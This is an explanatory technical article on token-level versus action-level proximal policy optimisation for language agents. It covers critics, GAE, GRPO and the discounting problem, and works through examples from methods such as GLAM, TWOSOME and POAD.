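# Token-level proximal policy optimisation for language agents

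## Language agents, policy gradients and PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it improves a program's behaviour by trial and error, using rewards instead of worked examples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. It later became a standard method for training large language models. Researchers now also use it to train language agents, which are language models that operate environments such as websites and code repositories by writing text.

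A robot controller sends its motors one set of signals per timestep, so each set is clearly one decision. A language agent writes its instructions in tokens, units of text the size of a word or part of one, and it may write hundreds before the environment reacts. PPO can treat each token as a decision, or it can treat everything the agent writes before the next reaction as one decision, and the two choices can train the model differently.

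### A shopping task as a string of tokens

WebShop is a simulated online shop in which researchers train and test agents. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes a transcript of a complete purchase by Qwen2.5, an open-weight language model. The task is to buy a women's hoodie in vintage camo, size large, for less than 60 dollars and within ten actions. Each turn consists of an observation and the agent's response to it. The observation contains the task, the text of the current page and a list of permitted actions. The response starts with reasoning about what to do next and ends with a command, set between tags, that the shop can execute. The agent's first command is a search for "holiday hoodie vintage camo large dry clean", and the shop returns a page of results and a reward of 0.

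In the next four turns, the agent clicks on a unisex "Pug Life" hoodie, selects size large, selects vintage camo and presses the buy button. The shop returns a reward above zero only after the last of these actions, in this case 0.8. The trajectory is the whole record of observations, responses and rewards.

For training, the software joins the text of the trajectory into one long sequence,

$$o_1,\; y_1,\; o_2,\; y_2,\; \ldots,\; o_5,\; y_5,$$

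where $o_k$ stands for all the tokens of the observation at turn $k$ and $y_k$ for all the tokens of the response. The observation tokens have to be there, because each response depends on the page that came before it. But the shop wrote them. If training raised the probability of every token in a successful trajectory, the model would also learn to recite product listings.

A mask keeps the environment's tokens out of the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) while leaving them in the context. Each token that the model wrote gets a 1, each token from the environment gets a 0, and the training code multiplies each token's loss by that number. Reasoning tokens get a 1 even though the shop never acts on them. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) write their training objective for coding agents this way in *Explore More, Drift Less*. Li and colleagues describe the mask as the straightforward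 way to extend a single-response method to many turns.

### Policy, return and advantage

A policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a language agent the policy is the language model itself, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The return from step $t$ is the reward still to come,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \ldots,$$

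where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. With $\gamma = 1$ the return in the hoodie example is 0.8 from every one of the five turns. On its own, then, the return does not separate a useful click from a wasted one.

The advantage is meant to do that. Let $V(s)$ be the return that the current policy earns on average from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the average return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then carries on with the same policy. The advantage is the difference,

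$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

It is positive when the action beats the policy's own average at that point and negative when it falls short.

The exact value of $V$ is unknown, so PPO trains a second model, the critic, to predict it. Li and colleagues build theirs from a pretrained language model by adding a new output layer that produces a single number. Training then reduces the squared error between the critic's predictions and the returns that followed. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that a critic essentially doubles the memory needed for training.

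Once there is an estimate $\hat{A}_t$ of the advantage at each step, the policy gradient shows how to change the parameters:

$$\hat{g} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over the steps in a batch of collected data, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make action $a_t$ more likely. RLHF Book's *Lecture 3* explains the formula in terms of two questions: which action was taken, and how good was it? The update makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and it is larger when the advantage is further from zero.

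### The clipped objective

Collecting trajectories is slow, so it would be wasteful to use each batch for only one small step. After that step, however, the policy is no longer quite the one that generated the data. Schulman and colleagues observed that taking repeated steps on the same data with the plain policy gradient often leads to destructively large policy updates.

PPO's answer begins with the probability ratio,

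$$\rho_t(\theta) = \dfrac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the data. The ratio starts at 1 and moves away from it as training makes the action more or less likely. PPO then maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

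The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$ by replacing any value outside that range with the nearer limit. Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

The effect of taking the minimum depends on the sign of the advantage. Suppose an action has an advantage of 2 and training has already made it 1.5 times as likely as before. The unclipped product is 3 and the clipped one, with the ratio capped at 1.2, is 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, which stays the same if the ratio rises further, so the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −2 instead, the products are −3 and −2.4. The minimum is now the unclipped −3, so the gradient is not zero and the update lowers the ratio. Clipping therefore stops an update that has already gone far enough in the intended direction, but still allows one that corrects a mistake.

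On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The best of several variants that penalised large policy changes averaged 0.74, and the version with neither safeguard averaged −0.39, worse than random. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, far smaller than a language model, so the results are better evidence for using some safeguard than for any particular value of $\epsilon$.

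### Generalised advantage estimation

PPO usually gets its advantages from generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which combines the rewards with the critic's predictions. It starts from the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which measures how much better or worse things look after the step than the critic predicted before it. GAE then works backwards from the end of the trajectory:

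$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat{A}_{t+1}.$$

After the final step, both $V$ and $\hat{A}$ are zero. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors contribute to $\hat{A}$ at earlier steps.

Take the last three turns of the hoodie purchase as three steps, with $\gamma = 1$ and some invented critic predictions.

| Step | Reward | Critic's prediction before the step | $\delta_t$ | $\hat{A}_t$ with $\lambda = 0$ | $\hat{A}_t$ with $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\hat{A}_t$ with $\lambda = 1$ |
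|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Select large | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.244 | 0.3 |
| 2. Select vintage camo | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 3. Buy | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The errors are 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 at step 3, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 at step 2 and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 at step 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the advantage at step 3 equals its error, 0.4. The advantage is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.16 at step 2 and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.244 at step 1.

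In the second row, PPO discourages the colour click when $\lambda = 0$, because the critic's prediction fell after it, but encourages the click when $\lambda = 0.9$, because the purchase then went better than the critic had predicted. A low $\lambda$ makes the advantage depend more on the critic's later predictions, so errors in those predictions bias it. At $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is the actual return minus the critic's prediction at that step (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 for the colour click). This removes the bias from later predictions but adds variance, because the return depends on every chance event in the rest of the trajectory.

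Each step here was a whole turn. The same recursion applies when each step is a token, but the trajectory then has hundreds of steps, and a $\gamma$ or $\lambda$ below 1 compounds over all of them.

### GRPO: comparing attempts instead of training a critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, has no critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts at the hoodie task earn 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.4, so the successful attempts get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1. Every token the agent wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. In the purchase above, this would include the tokens of the opening search, even though the task told the agent to leave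 size and colour out of its search terms. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Pu and colleagues calculate that when an agent solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has only a 34% chance of containing both a success and a failure.

### From one response to many turns

PPO came to language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to predict which of several answers people will prefer. They then run a loop in which the language model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm such as PPO updates the language model (RLHF Book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) dates this phase to 2022–2023, beginning with OpenAI's InstructGPT, and puts the typical answer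 at about 500 tokens.

In that setting, one response ends the episode, and it is convenient to treat each token as a step. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. Nothing else changes the text, and the response is scored at the end.

According to Zhang, an agent's trajectory can span 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-repair set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. After each response, the environment inserts text that the model did not write and cannot fully predict. The reward may come dozens of turns after the decision that earned it. Credit assignment, which means working out how much each decision contributed to the result, can therefore be done at two levels, across turns and across the tokens within a turn. Zhang accordingly describes the action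 as a token in single-response training and as a complete response in agent training.

*TRCA* (2026), in a review of methods for agents, states that reinforcement learning for language models still takes most of its optimisation methods from RLHF. Li and colleagues observe more narrowly that PPO for agents typically still counts each token as a step, a convention carried over from single-turn training.

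### PPO and GRPO in 2026

GRPO is the more common choice for agents. Pu and colleagues judge that the PPO and GRPO family dominates agent training, "GRPO especially", though PPO-style methods remain in use for large agentic models. A survey, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), treats PPO as the long-standing default and GRPO as the newer, efficient alternative. These are researchers' impressions rather than counts, but the experiments are consistent with them. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), for instance, reports GRPO results in its main text and uses PPO in an appendix to check that the findings carry over.

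For very long tasks, however, some recent work has returned to using a critic. The Chinese company Z.ai trained earlier versions of its open GLM models with GRPO. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, it switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2 because attempts ran so long that they had to be split into pieces, which made group averages awkward to use. Hou and colleagues, whose method was used in training GLM-5.2, add that GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, while the policy continues to change. In their test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a 30-billion-parameter model solved 23.0% before training, 27.0% after GRPO with their modified clipping and 29.8% after their critic-based method. *CompactionRL* (2026) also builds on PPO, for coding agents that summarise their own history when their context fills up.

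Researchers who use a critic disagree about which unit PPO should treat as the decision. Li and colleagues use the complete response. Hou and colleagues kept the token, after finding that a critic with one value per step did worse. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate advantages for both turns and tokens. The turn's advantage sets the overall credit for a response, and token-level adjustments that average to zero within the response raise or lower the credit of individual tokens. Such mixtures are possible because the unit enters the clipped objective in three separate places: the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, the ratio $\rho_t$ with its clipping, and the average $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$. GRPO is already a mixture, with one advantage for the whole trajectory and a ratio for every token. The choice of unit therefore has to be considered separately for each of the three places.

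## Treating a whole action as one decision, and when this equals token-level updating

Two early systems, GLAM and TWOSOME, gave a language model a list of permitted commands and treated the choice of one command as a single decision. The model wrote no reasoning, so the command was the whole response. Agents now usually write free text and reason before they act, but these two systems are still the simplest examples of how an action's probability depends on the probabilities of its tokens. That relation determines when action-level and token-level updates are the same.

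### GLAM: scoring every command on a list

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) tested GLAM in BabyAI-Text, a grid world that the agent perceives only through written descriptions. The agent stands in a room of objects, receives a goal such as picking one up, and has six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle.

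A language model gives probabilities to tokens, so GLAM has to build the probability of a command from them. If the command $a$ consists of the tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, the probability that the model writes it in state $s$ is the product

$$p_\theta(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(w_i \mid s, w_{<i}),$$

where $w_{<i}$ stands for the tokens of the command before $w_i$. GLAM computes this product for all six commands and divides each by their total, which is the same as applying a softmax to the log-probabilities. If the model gives "go forward" a probability of 0.02 and the other five commands 0.03 between them, the agent goes forward 40% of the time. PPO then works with whole commands: each has one advantage and one probability ratio, and the critic makes one prediction per observation. Carta and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, in which each new token is an action.

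The scoring takes a lot of computation, because the model has to process every command on the list before each step, but it worked well. With Flan-T5, a model of 780 million parameters, the agent succeeded in 80% of its tasks after 250,000 steps and in 90% after about 600,000. A version of the same network without the pretrained language knowledge was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. This is evidence for starting from a pretrained model, but it does not test actions against tokens, since all the agents in the comparison chose whole commands.

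### TWOSOME: correcting for length

Multiplying token probabilities penalises long commands. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, the five-token command "Pick up the tomato" gets about 0.031, while a four-token command gets 0.0625. The agent would then choose the shorter command twice as often.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, dealt with this in TWOSOME by dividing each command's log-probability by its length $L(a)$ before the softmax:

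$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \dfrac{\exp\left(\log p_\theta(a \mid s)/L(a)\right)}{\sum_{b} \exp\left(\log p_\theta(b \mid s)/L(b)\right)}.$$

The denominator sums over the permitted commands. When $L$ is the number of tokens, each command's score is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so the two commands above both score 0.5.

Normalising by token count can overcorrect. The model splits "chop" into "ch", with probability 0.1, and "op", which is almost certain after "ch", with probability 0.95. The product is 0.095, but the geometric mean is 0.31, so the split alone roughly triples the score. Tan and colleagues therefore preferred to normalise by word count, which leaves "chop" at 0.095.

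The comparison used the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA on two tasks in Overcooked, a cooking game, and two in VirtualHome, a simulated household. Correcting for length by counting words produced the best policy in all four tasks. Without any correction, the agent learned quickly at first, but its performance then dropped suddenly in three of the four. Counting tokens instead made training more stable but slowed it in Overcooked. Each curve averages only three runs, but the effect is large enough to show that length cannot be ignored when an agent chooses among ready-made commands.

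Neither system can handle an agent that writes freely, because the number of possible commands grows exponentially with their length and they can't all be listed.

### "Walk to kitchen"

*Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) raises another objection to action-level training. In its example, an agent chooses among three commands that differ only in the last token, and the right one is "Walk to kitchen". Training raises the joint probability of that command, but it is uncertain how much of the increase goes to "kitchen", the only token that distinguishes it from the other two.

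Some invented probabilities show the difficulty:

| Token | Before | If only "kitchen" changes | If only "Walk" changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| kitchen | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| **Whole command** | **0.18** | **0.216** | **0.216** |

Both changes make the command 1.2 times as likely, so its joint probability is the same after either one. But only the change to "kitchen" makes the agent better at choosing the room.

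However, gradient ascent favours some tokens over others. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token and turns these scores into probabilities. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. This gradient is 0.20 for "Walk", 0.10 for "to" and 0.75 for "kitchen", so gradient ascent favours "kitchen" most. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) derives the same pattern for GRPO, where unlikely tokens produce large gradients and tokens with a probability near 1 produce very small ones. *GMTS* (2026) also connects the size of the gradient to entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

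Tokens with lower probabilities therefore get a larger push, whether or not they are more important. If "Walk" had a probability of 0.25 and "kitchen" 0.80, the joint probability would still be 0.18, but "Walk" would get the largest push. Because all the tokens share the network's parameters, the resulting changes in probability also depend on how their gradients interact.

### The gradient identity

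When an agent writes freely, its policy is the language model's own distribution, so $\pi_\theta = p_\theta$. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_i \mid s, w_{<i}).$$

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, state this as a lemma for agents, and add that without discounting the two descriptions also assign the same return to each trajectory. Now multiply both sides by one advantage $\hat{A}$ for the whole response:

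$$\hat{A}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{A}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_i \mid s, w_{<i}).$$

The left side is the action-level policy gradient, and the right side is the token-level policy gradient when every token has the same advantage. They are equal for every response, not just on average. With an advantage of 2, both updates raise the logits of "Walk", "to" and "kitchen" by 0.4, 0.2 and 1.5, before scaling by the learning rate.

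The uncertainty in the "Walk to kitchen" objection therefore comes from giving all three tokens the same advantage. An algorithm that treats each token as a decision but copies one advantage to all of them has the same problem.

The equality also requires fresh data, meaning responses generated by the current policy. In that case every probability ratio is 1, clipping has no effect, and the gradient of PPO's objective is the plain policy gradient. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, describe two ways data stop being fresh. First, PPO usually makes several updates from the same batch. Second, most systems generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. Tan and colleagues used each sample only once because they found that repeated updates made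 training unstable.

Finally, the update has to add up the tokens' gradients without dividing by the length of the response. TWOSOME does divide, and its list of permitted commands causes a further difference. Write $g(a) = \log p_\theta(a \mid s)/L(a)$ for the length-corrected score of a command. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta\, g(a) - \sum_b \pi_\theta(b \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta\, g(b).$$

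The second term involves the tokens of every command on the list, including those the agent did not choose. A token-level update on the chosen command has no such term. If the advantages are exact, the extra term averages out over many samples, because exact advantages average to zero under the policy, but it is present in any actual batch. GLAM has the same extra term, with $L = 1$.

The list also weakens the objection in Wen and colleagues' only example. All three of their commands start with "Walk to", so those tokens contribute the same factor to every score and cancel in the softmax. When choosing from that list, GLAM or TWOSOME could raise the probability of going to the kitchen only through the last token. The objection does apply to commands that differ in several places and to agents that write without a list.

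### Three places where the updates can differ

Each condition for the equality corresponds to one part of PPO's objective.

A critic that makes a prediction after every token can give "Walk" and "kitchen" different advantages, in which case the identity no longer holds, even on fresh data.

When PPO reuses data, the probability ratio of a response between the new and old policies is the product of its tokens' ratios. If an update makes each of 100 tokens 1% more likely, every token's ratio is 1.01, well inside PPO's usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the response's ratio is about 2.7. If the advantage is positive, clipping then removes the response's gradient in PPO with a response-level ratio, while PPO with token-level ratios keeps making the tokens more likely. Zheng and colleagues show that, with one shared reward, the token-level objective is a first-order approximation of the response-level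 one. The approximation is accurate when the policy has barely changed and gets worse as small changes accumulate.

In a batch with one response of 10 tokens and another of 100, averaging the loss over all 110 tokens multiplies the whole action-level update by a constant, which changes only the step size. Averaging within each response before averaging across responses divides the short response's sum by 10 and the long one's by 100, so a token in the short response counts ten times as much as a token in the long one.

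A method can choose the level separately for the advantage, the ratio and the average. POAD, which Wen and colleagues developed and compared with TWOSOME, computes the advantage and the ratio per token but gives every action equal weight in the average. Ren and colleagues combine token-level advantages with response-level ratios in Multiscale Policy Optimization (MPO), and also test versions that change one of these two choices.

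| Method | Advantage | Ratio and clipping | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAM and TWOSOME | Command | Command | Over commands |
| POAD | Token | Token | Within each action, then over actions |
| MPO | Token | Response | Over all tokens |
| MPO with token ratios | Token | Token | Over all tokens |
| MPO without token-level credit | Response | Response | Over all tokens |

GSPO, a relative of GRPO, uses one ratio per response but normalises it by length so that long responses do not produce extreme values (*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, 2025).

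MPO multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio for the whole response. When Ren and colleagues differentiate each token's term, they treat the other tokens' ratios as constants, which leaves the value of the response-level ratio unchanged but lets each token's gradient keep its own advantage. Without this step, only the sum of the advantages would affect the gradient, and the differences between tokens would disappear.

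### Is shared credit imprecise?

*Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) objects to applying an action's reward to all its tokens because some tokens contribute more to the action than others. This is clearly right for a single response, but the errors in crediting individual tokens can cancel over many responses.

Suppose the agent starts with either "Walk to" or "Go to", which the environment treats alike, and then names the kitchen 25% of the time whichever verb it used. Going to the kitchen earns a reward of 1 and going anywhere else earns 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the shared advantage is 0.75 after a success and −0.25 after a failure. The average credit for "Walk" is

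$$0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times (-0.25) = 0,$$

which is correct, because the verb makes no difference. "Kitchen" receives 0.75 every time it appears, which is also correct. But in any one success "Walk" gets as much credit as "kitchen". The standard deviation of its credit is about 0.43, so the average over 16 responses containing "Walk" would typically be off by 0.11, and over 1,600 by 0.011. An exact token-level advantage would be 0 for the verb every time.

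The result holds well beyond this example. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the general formula: replacing each token's exact advantage with the reward of the whole response leaves the expected token-level gradient unchanged. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so for any fixed beginning of a response,

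$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(w_i \mid s, w_{<i})\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_{w} \pi_\theta(w \mid s, w_{<i}) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Any part of the reward that was already determined before the token therefore contributes nothing on average, and chance events after the token also average out. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to cases where each token has its own unobservable reward. The response's reward still gives an unbiased estimate if it equals the discounted sum of those hidden rewards.

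Shared credit is thus "imprecise" in its variance, but not in its expected value. The variance can be a serious practical problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when a long text receives one final reward, it is hard to know which tokens were responsible. A token-level critic can reduce the variance but may introduce bias. Clipping can also introduce bias. Han and Hu show that once an algorithm clips the token ratios, the usual method of subtracting the group's mean reward generally no longer gives an unbiased estimate.

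For RLHF, *Back to Basics* (2024) concludes that modelling partial responses is unnecessary, since nothing outside the model changes the text before the reward arrives. For a multi-turn agent, if the data is fresh, the return of the whole trajectory can still serve as unbiased credit for every token, but the noise includes everything that happens in later turns. In the hoodie purchase, the credit for the opening search would depend on four later clicks and on every page the shop returned in between.

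## Treating each token as a decision, and the discounting problem

One way to reduce this noise is to train a critic that makes a prediction after every token, so that PPO can give each token its own advantage. The simplest version treats each token as a step, as in RLHF, continues the sequence from the last token of one action to the first token of the next, and applies the same discount factor at every step. Wen, Wan and colleagues call this naive token-level policy optimisation (NTPO) in *Reinforcing LLM Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, the 2024 conference version of the paper with the "Walk to kitchen" example. They show that it distorts the values of actions whenever the discount factor is below 1. Their method, POAD, discounts between actions but not within them.

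### How value reaches the first token

The environment rewards only complete actions, so in NTPO the last token of an action earns the action's reward and every other token earns 0. Suppose action $a_t$ has $n$ tokens. Write $w_{\le j}$ for the first $j$ of them, and $V(s_t, w_{\le j})$ for the return the agent can expect once it has written them. The critic learns these values through a backup, a rule that computes each value from the one after it:

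$$V(s_t, w_{\le j}) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \gamma_w\, V(s_t, w_{\le j+1}) & \text{if } j < n, \\ R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma_a\, V(s_{t+1}) & \text{if } j = n. \end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma_w$ is the discount between tokens of the same action and $\gamma_a$ the discount between actions. In NTPO they are equal, but writing them separately shows what each one does.

In action-level training, an action is worth $R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma_a V(s_{t+1})$, which can be called its full value. Working back from the last token, NTPO gives

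$$V(s_t, w_{\le j}) = \gamma_w^{\,n-j}\left[R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma_a V(s_{t+1})\right].$$

The discrepancy that Wen and colleagues derive is the difference between the two,

$$\left(1 - \gamma_w^{\,n-j}\right)\left[R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma_a V(s_{t+1})\right].$$

It is zero when $\gamma_w = 1$. When $\gamma_w$ is below 1, it grows with the number of tokens the agent still has to write. The table gives the share of the full value left at the first token.

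| Tokens in the action | Share left with $\gamma_w = 0.95$ | Share left with $\gamma_w = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 0.0015 | 0.28 |

Discounting shrinks the reward moderately for a short command, but leaves almost nothing for a long one. In one of the paper's test environments, the agent writes a program and receives a score between 0 and 1 if the program runs, or −1 if it crashes. With 128 tokens and a factor of 0.95, a score of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.0012 at the first token, and the −1 for a crash to about −0.0015. The two outcomes differ by 1.8 at the last token but by less than 0.003 at the first, so a critic would have to be accurate to about a thousandth to tell them apart there.

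The value of the next state, $V(s_{t+1})$, is also too low, because NTPO discounts it at every token of the later actions. If an episode has five actions of eight tokens each and a reward of 1 after the last, discounting by 0.95 per action gives the first action a value of $0.95^4 = 0.81$. NTPO discounts by 0.95 per token, and 39 tokens follow the first, so the first token's value is $0.95^{39} = 0.14$.

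### When the discount changes the choice

Low values would do little harm if they were all low by the same proportion. The trouble is that actions differ in length. Suppose the agent can choose between a three-token action with a full value of 1.0 and a ten-token action with a full value of 1.2. The longer one is better. But at the first token, with a factor of 0.95, the values are

$$0.95^2 \times 1.0 = 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95^9 \times 1.2 = 0.76,$$

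and an agent trained on them learns to start the shorter action. The longer action would have to be worth 1.43 times as much as the shorter one to break even. The threshold is the same if the two actions share their opening words and separate later, because the longer one still has seven more tokens to go.

Each extra token reduces the value by 5%, as much as a whole extra action does in action-level training with the same discount factor. TWOSOME's length correction does not address this, because it adjusts the probabilities of commands, not their values.

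With penalties the preference reverses, and the discount makes a long failure look much better than a short one. If a ten-token program and a 100-token program both crash and earn −1, the short one is worth −0.63 at its first token and the long one −0.006.

Wen and colleagues interpret the discrepancy differently, saying that NTPO in effect assumes later words in a sentence are more expressive than earlier ones, which is not how language works. This is only partly right. If every action has eight tokens, the discount multiplies all the values at a given position by the same number, so the best token at that position is still the best and the ranking of actions does not change, whether the decisive word comes first or last.

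The discount does change the size of the advantages, because it shrinks the values used to compute them. If the decisive word is the first of eight, it gets 0.70 of the advantage it would have without discounting, and if it is the last, it gets all of it. PPO therefore gives less weight to early choices, which partly supports the authors' interpretation. But the agent comes to prefer the wrong action because the actions differ in length, not because of where the important words are.

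Some developers might want shorter actions, particularly from an agent that rambles. A separate length penalty would be easier to control for this purpose than the discount factor, which also determines how strongly training favours finishing soon.

### Discounting only between actions

The simplest way to remove the discrepancy is to set both factors to 1, but then the agent may have no reason to finish quickly. In VirtualHome, for example, the only reward is 1 for completing the task, so without discounting, a success after 40 actions is worth as much as one after five.

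Wen and colleagues instead set $\gamma_w = 1$ and keep $\gamma_a$ below 1. They call the resulting rule the Bellman backup with Action Decomposition (BAD), and POAD is PPO with this backup:

$$V(s_t, w_{\le j}) \leftarrow \begin{cases} V(s_t, w_{\le j+1}) & \text{if } j < n, \\ R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\, V(s_{t+1}) & \text{if } j = n. \end{cases}$$

The three-token and ten-token actions are now worth 1.0 and 1.2 from the first token to the last. The authors also prove that the optimal values agree with those of action-level training. The idea is that choosing the best first token, given the best second token, and so on to the end of the action, is the same as choosing the best complete action. This holds only if no factor depends on the number of tokens.

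Tokens can still get different amounts of credit without a discount. The paper illustrates this with an agent that should turn on a television and writes either "Turn on TV" or "Turn off TV". Suppose it writes each half the time and earns 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one.

1. After "Turn", either action is still possible, so the value is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0.
2. After "Turn on" the value is 1, and after "Turn off" it is −1.
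3. "TV" follows in both cases and leaves the value as it was.

The credit for a token is the change in value when the agent writes it. "Turn" gets 0, "on" gets 1, "off" gets −1 and "TV" gets 0. Shared credit would give all three tokens of "Turn on TV" a 1.

The paper tests on a small scale whether a trained critic finds these values. The agent has to open a microwave, put a pancake in and close the door within five steps. The authors collected 1,000 examples from a random policy and trained three critics on them, using action-level, naive token-level and BAD backups. The BAD critic assigned most of the credit to "open" and "close" and little to "the microwave". Its credit for the decisive word was much closer to the action-level critic's credit for the whole command than the naive token-level critic's was. The task is easy because the first word of each command determines the rest, but the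 result shows that a critic can learn such differences from rewards that arrive only at the end of an action.

### POAD's critic and policy losses

The critic in POAD minimises the squared difference between each prediction and its target. For a batch of $T$ actions, where action $t$ has $n_t$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{1}{n_t}\left(\left[R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma \bar{V}(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t, w_{\le n_t})\right]^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{n_t-1}\left[\bar{V}(s_t, w_{\le j+1}) - V(s_t, w_{\le j})\right]^2\right).$$

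The bar marks a target network, an older copy of the critic that the training code refreshes at intervals so that the targets do not move with every update. The part with the reward connects one action to the next and is the only part with a discount. The sum over $j$ passes value back from token to token within the action.

The published formula has no term that trains $\bar{V}(s_{t+1})$, the predicted value before the agent has written anything in the new state, even though it uses that prediction as a target. A working critic has to learn this prediction too, which would take one more term in the sum.

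The policy loss is PPO's clipped objective with a separate ratio and advantage for every token:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{j=1}^{n_t}\min\left(\rho_{t,j}\hat{A}_{t,j},\; \text{clip}(\rho_{t,j},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_{t,j}\right).$$

The advantages $\hat{A}_{t,j}$ come from GAE, computed on the token-level values.

Because POAD divides by $n_t$, its policy update would differ from the action-level one even if every token in an action had the same advantage. The paper's consistency proof covers which actions are best, not the individual updates.

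### The POAD experiments

Wen and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 in three environments. They used LLaMA2-7B for Overcooked and VirtualHome, where the agent chooses among about ten commands of five to ten tokens each. They used CodeLLaMA-7B for DataSciCoding, an environment they built, where the agent writes up to 128 tokens of code to train a classifier on one of six datasets. If the program crashes, the agent can use the error message to try again. The score for a working program is the classifier's ROC AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones. The learning curves for Overcooked and VirtualHome average three seeds.

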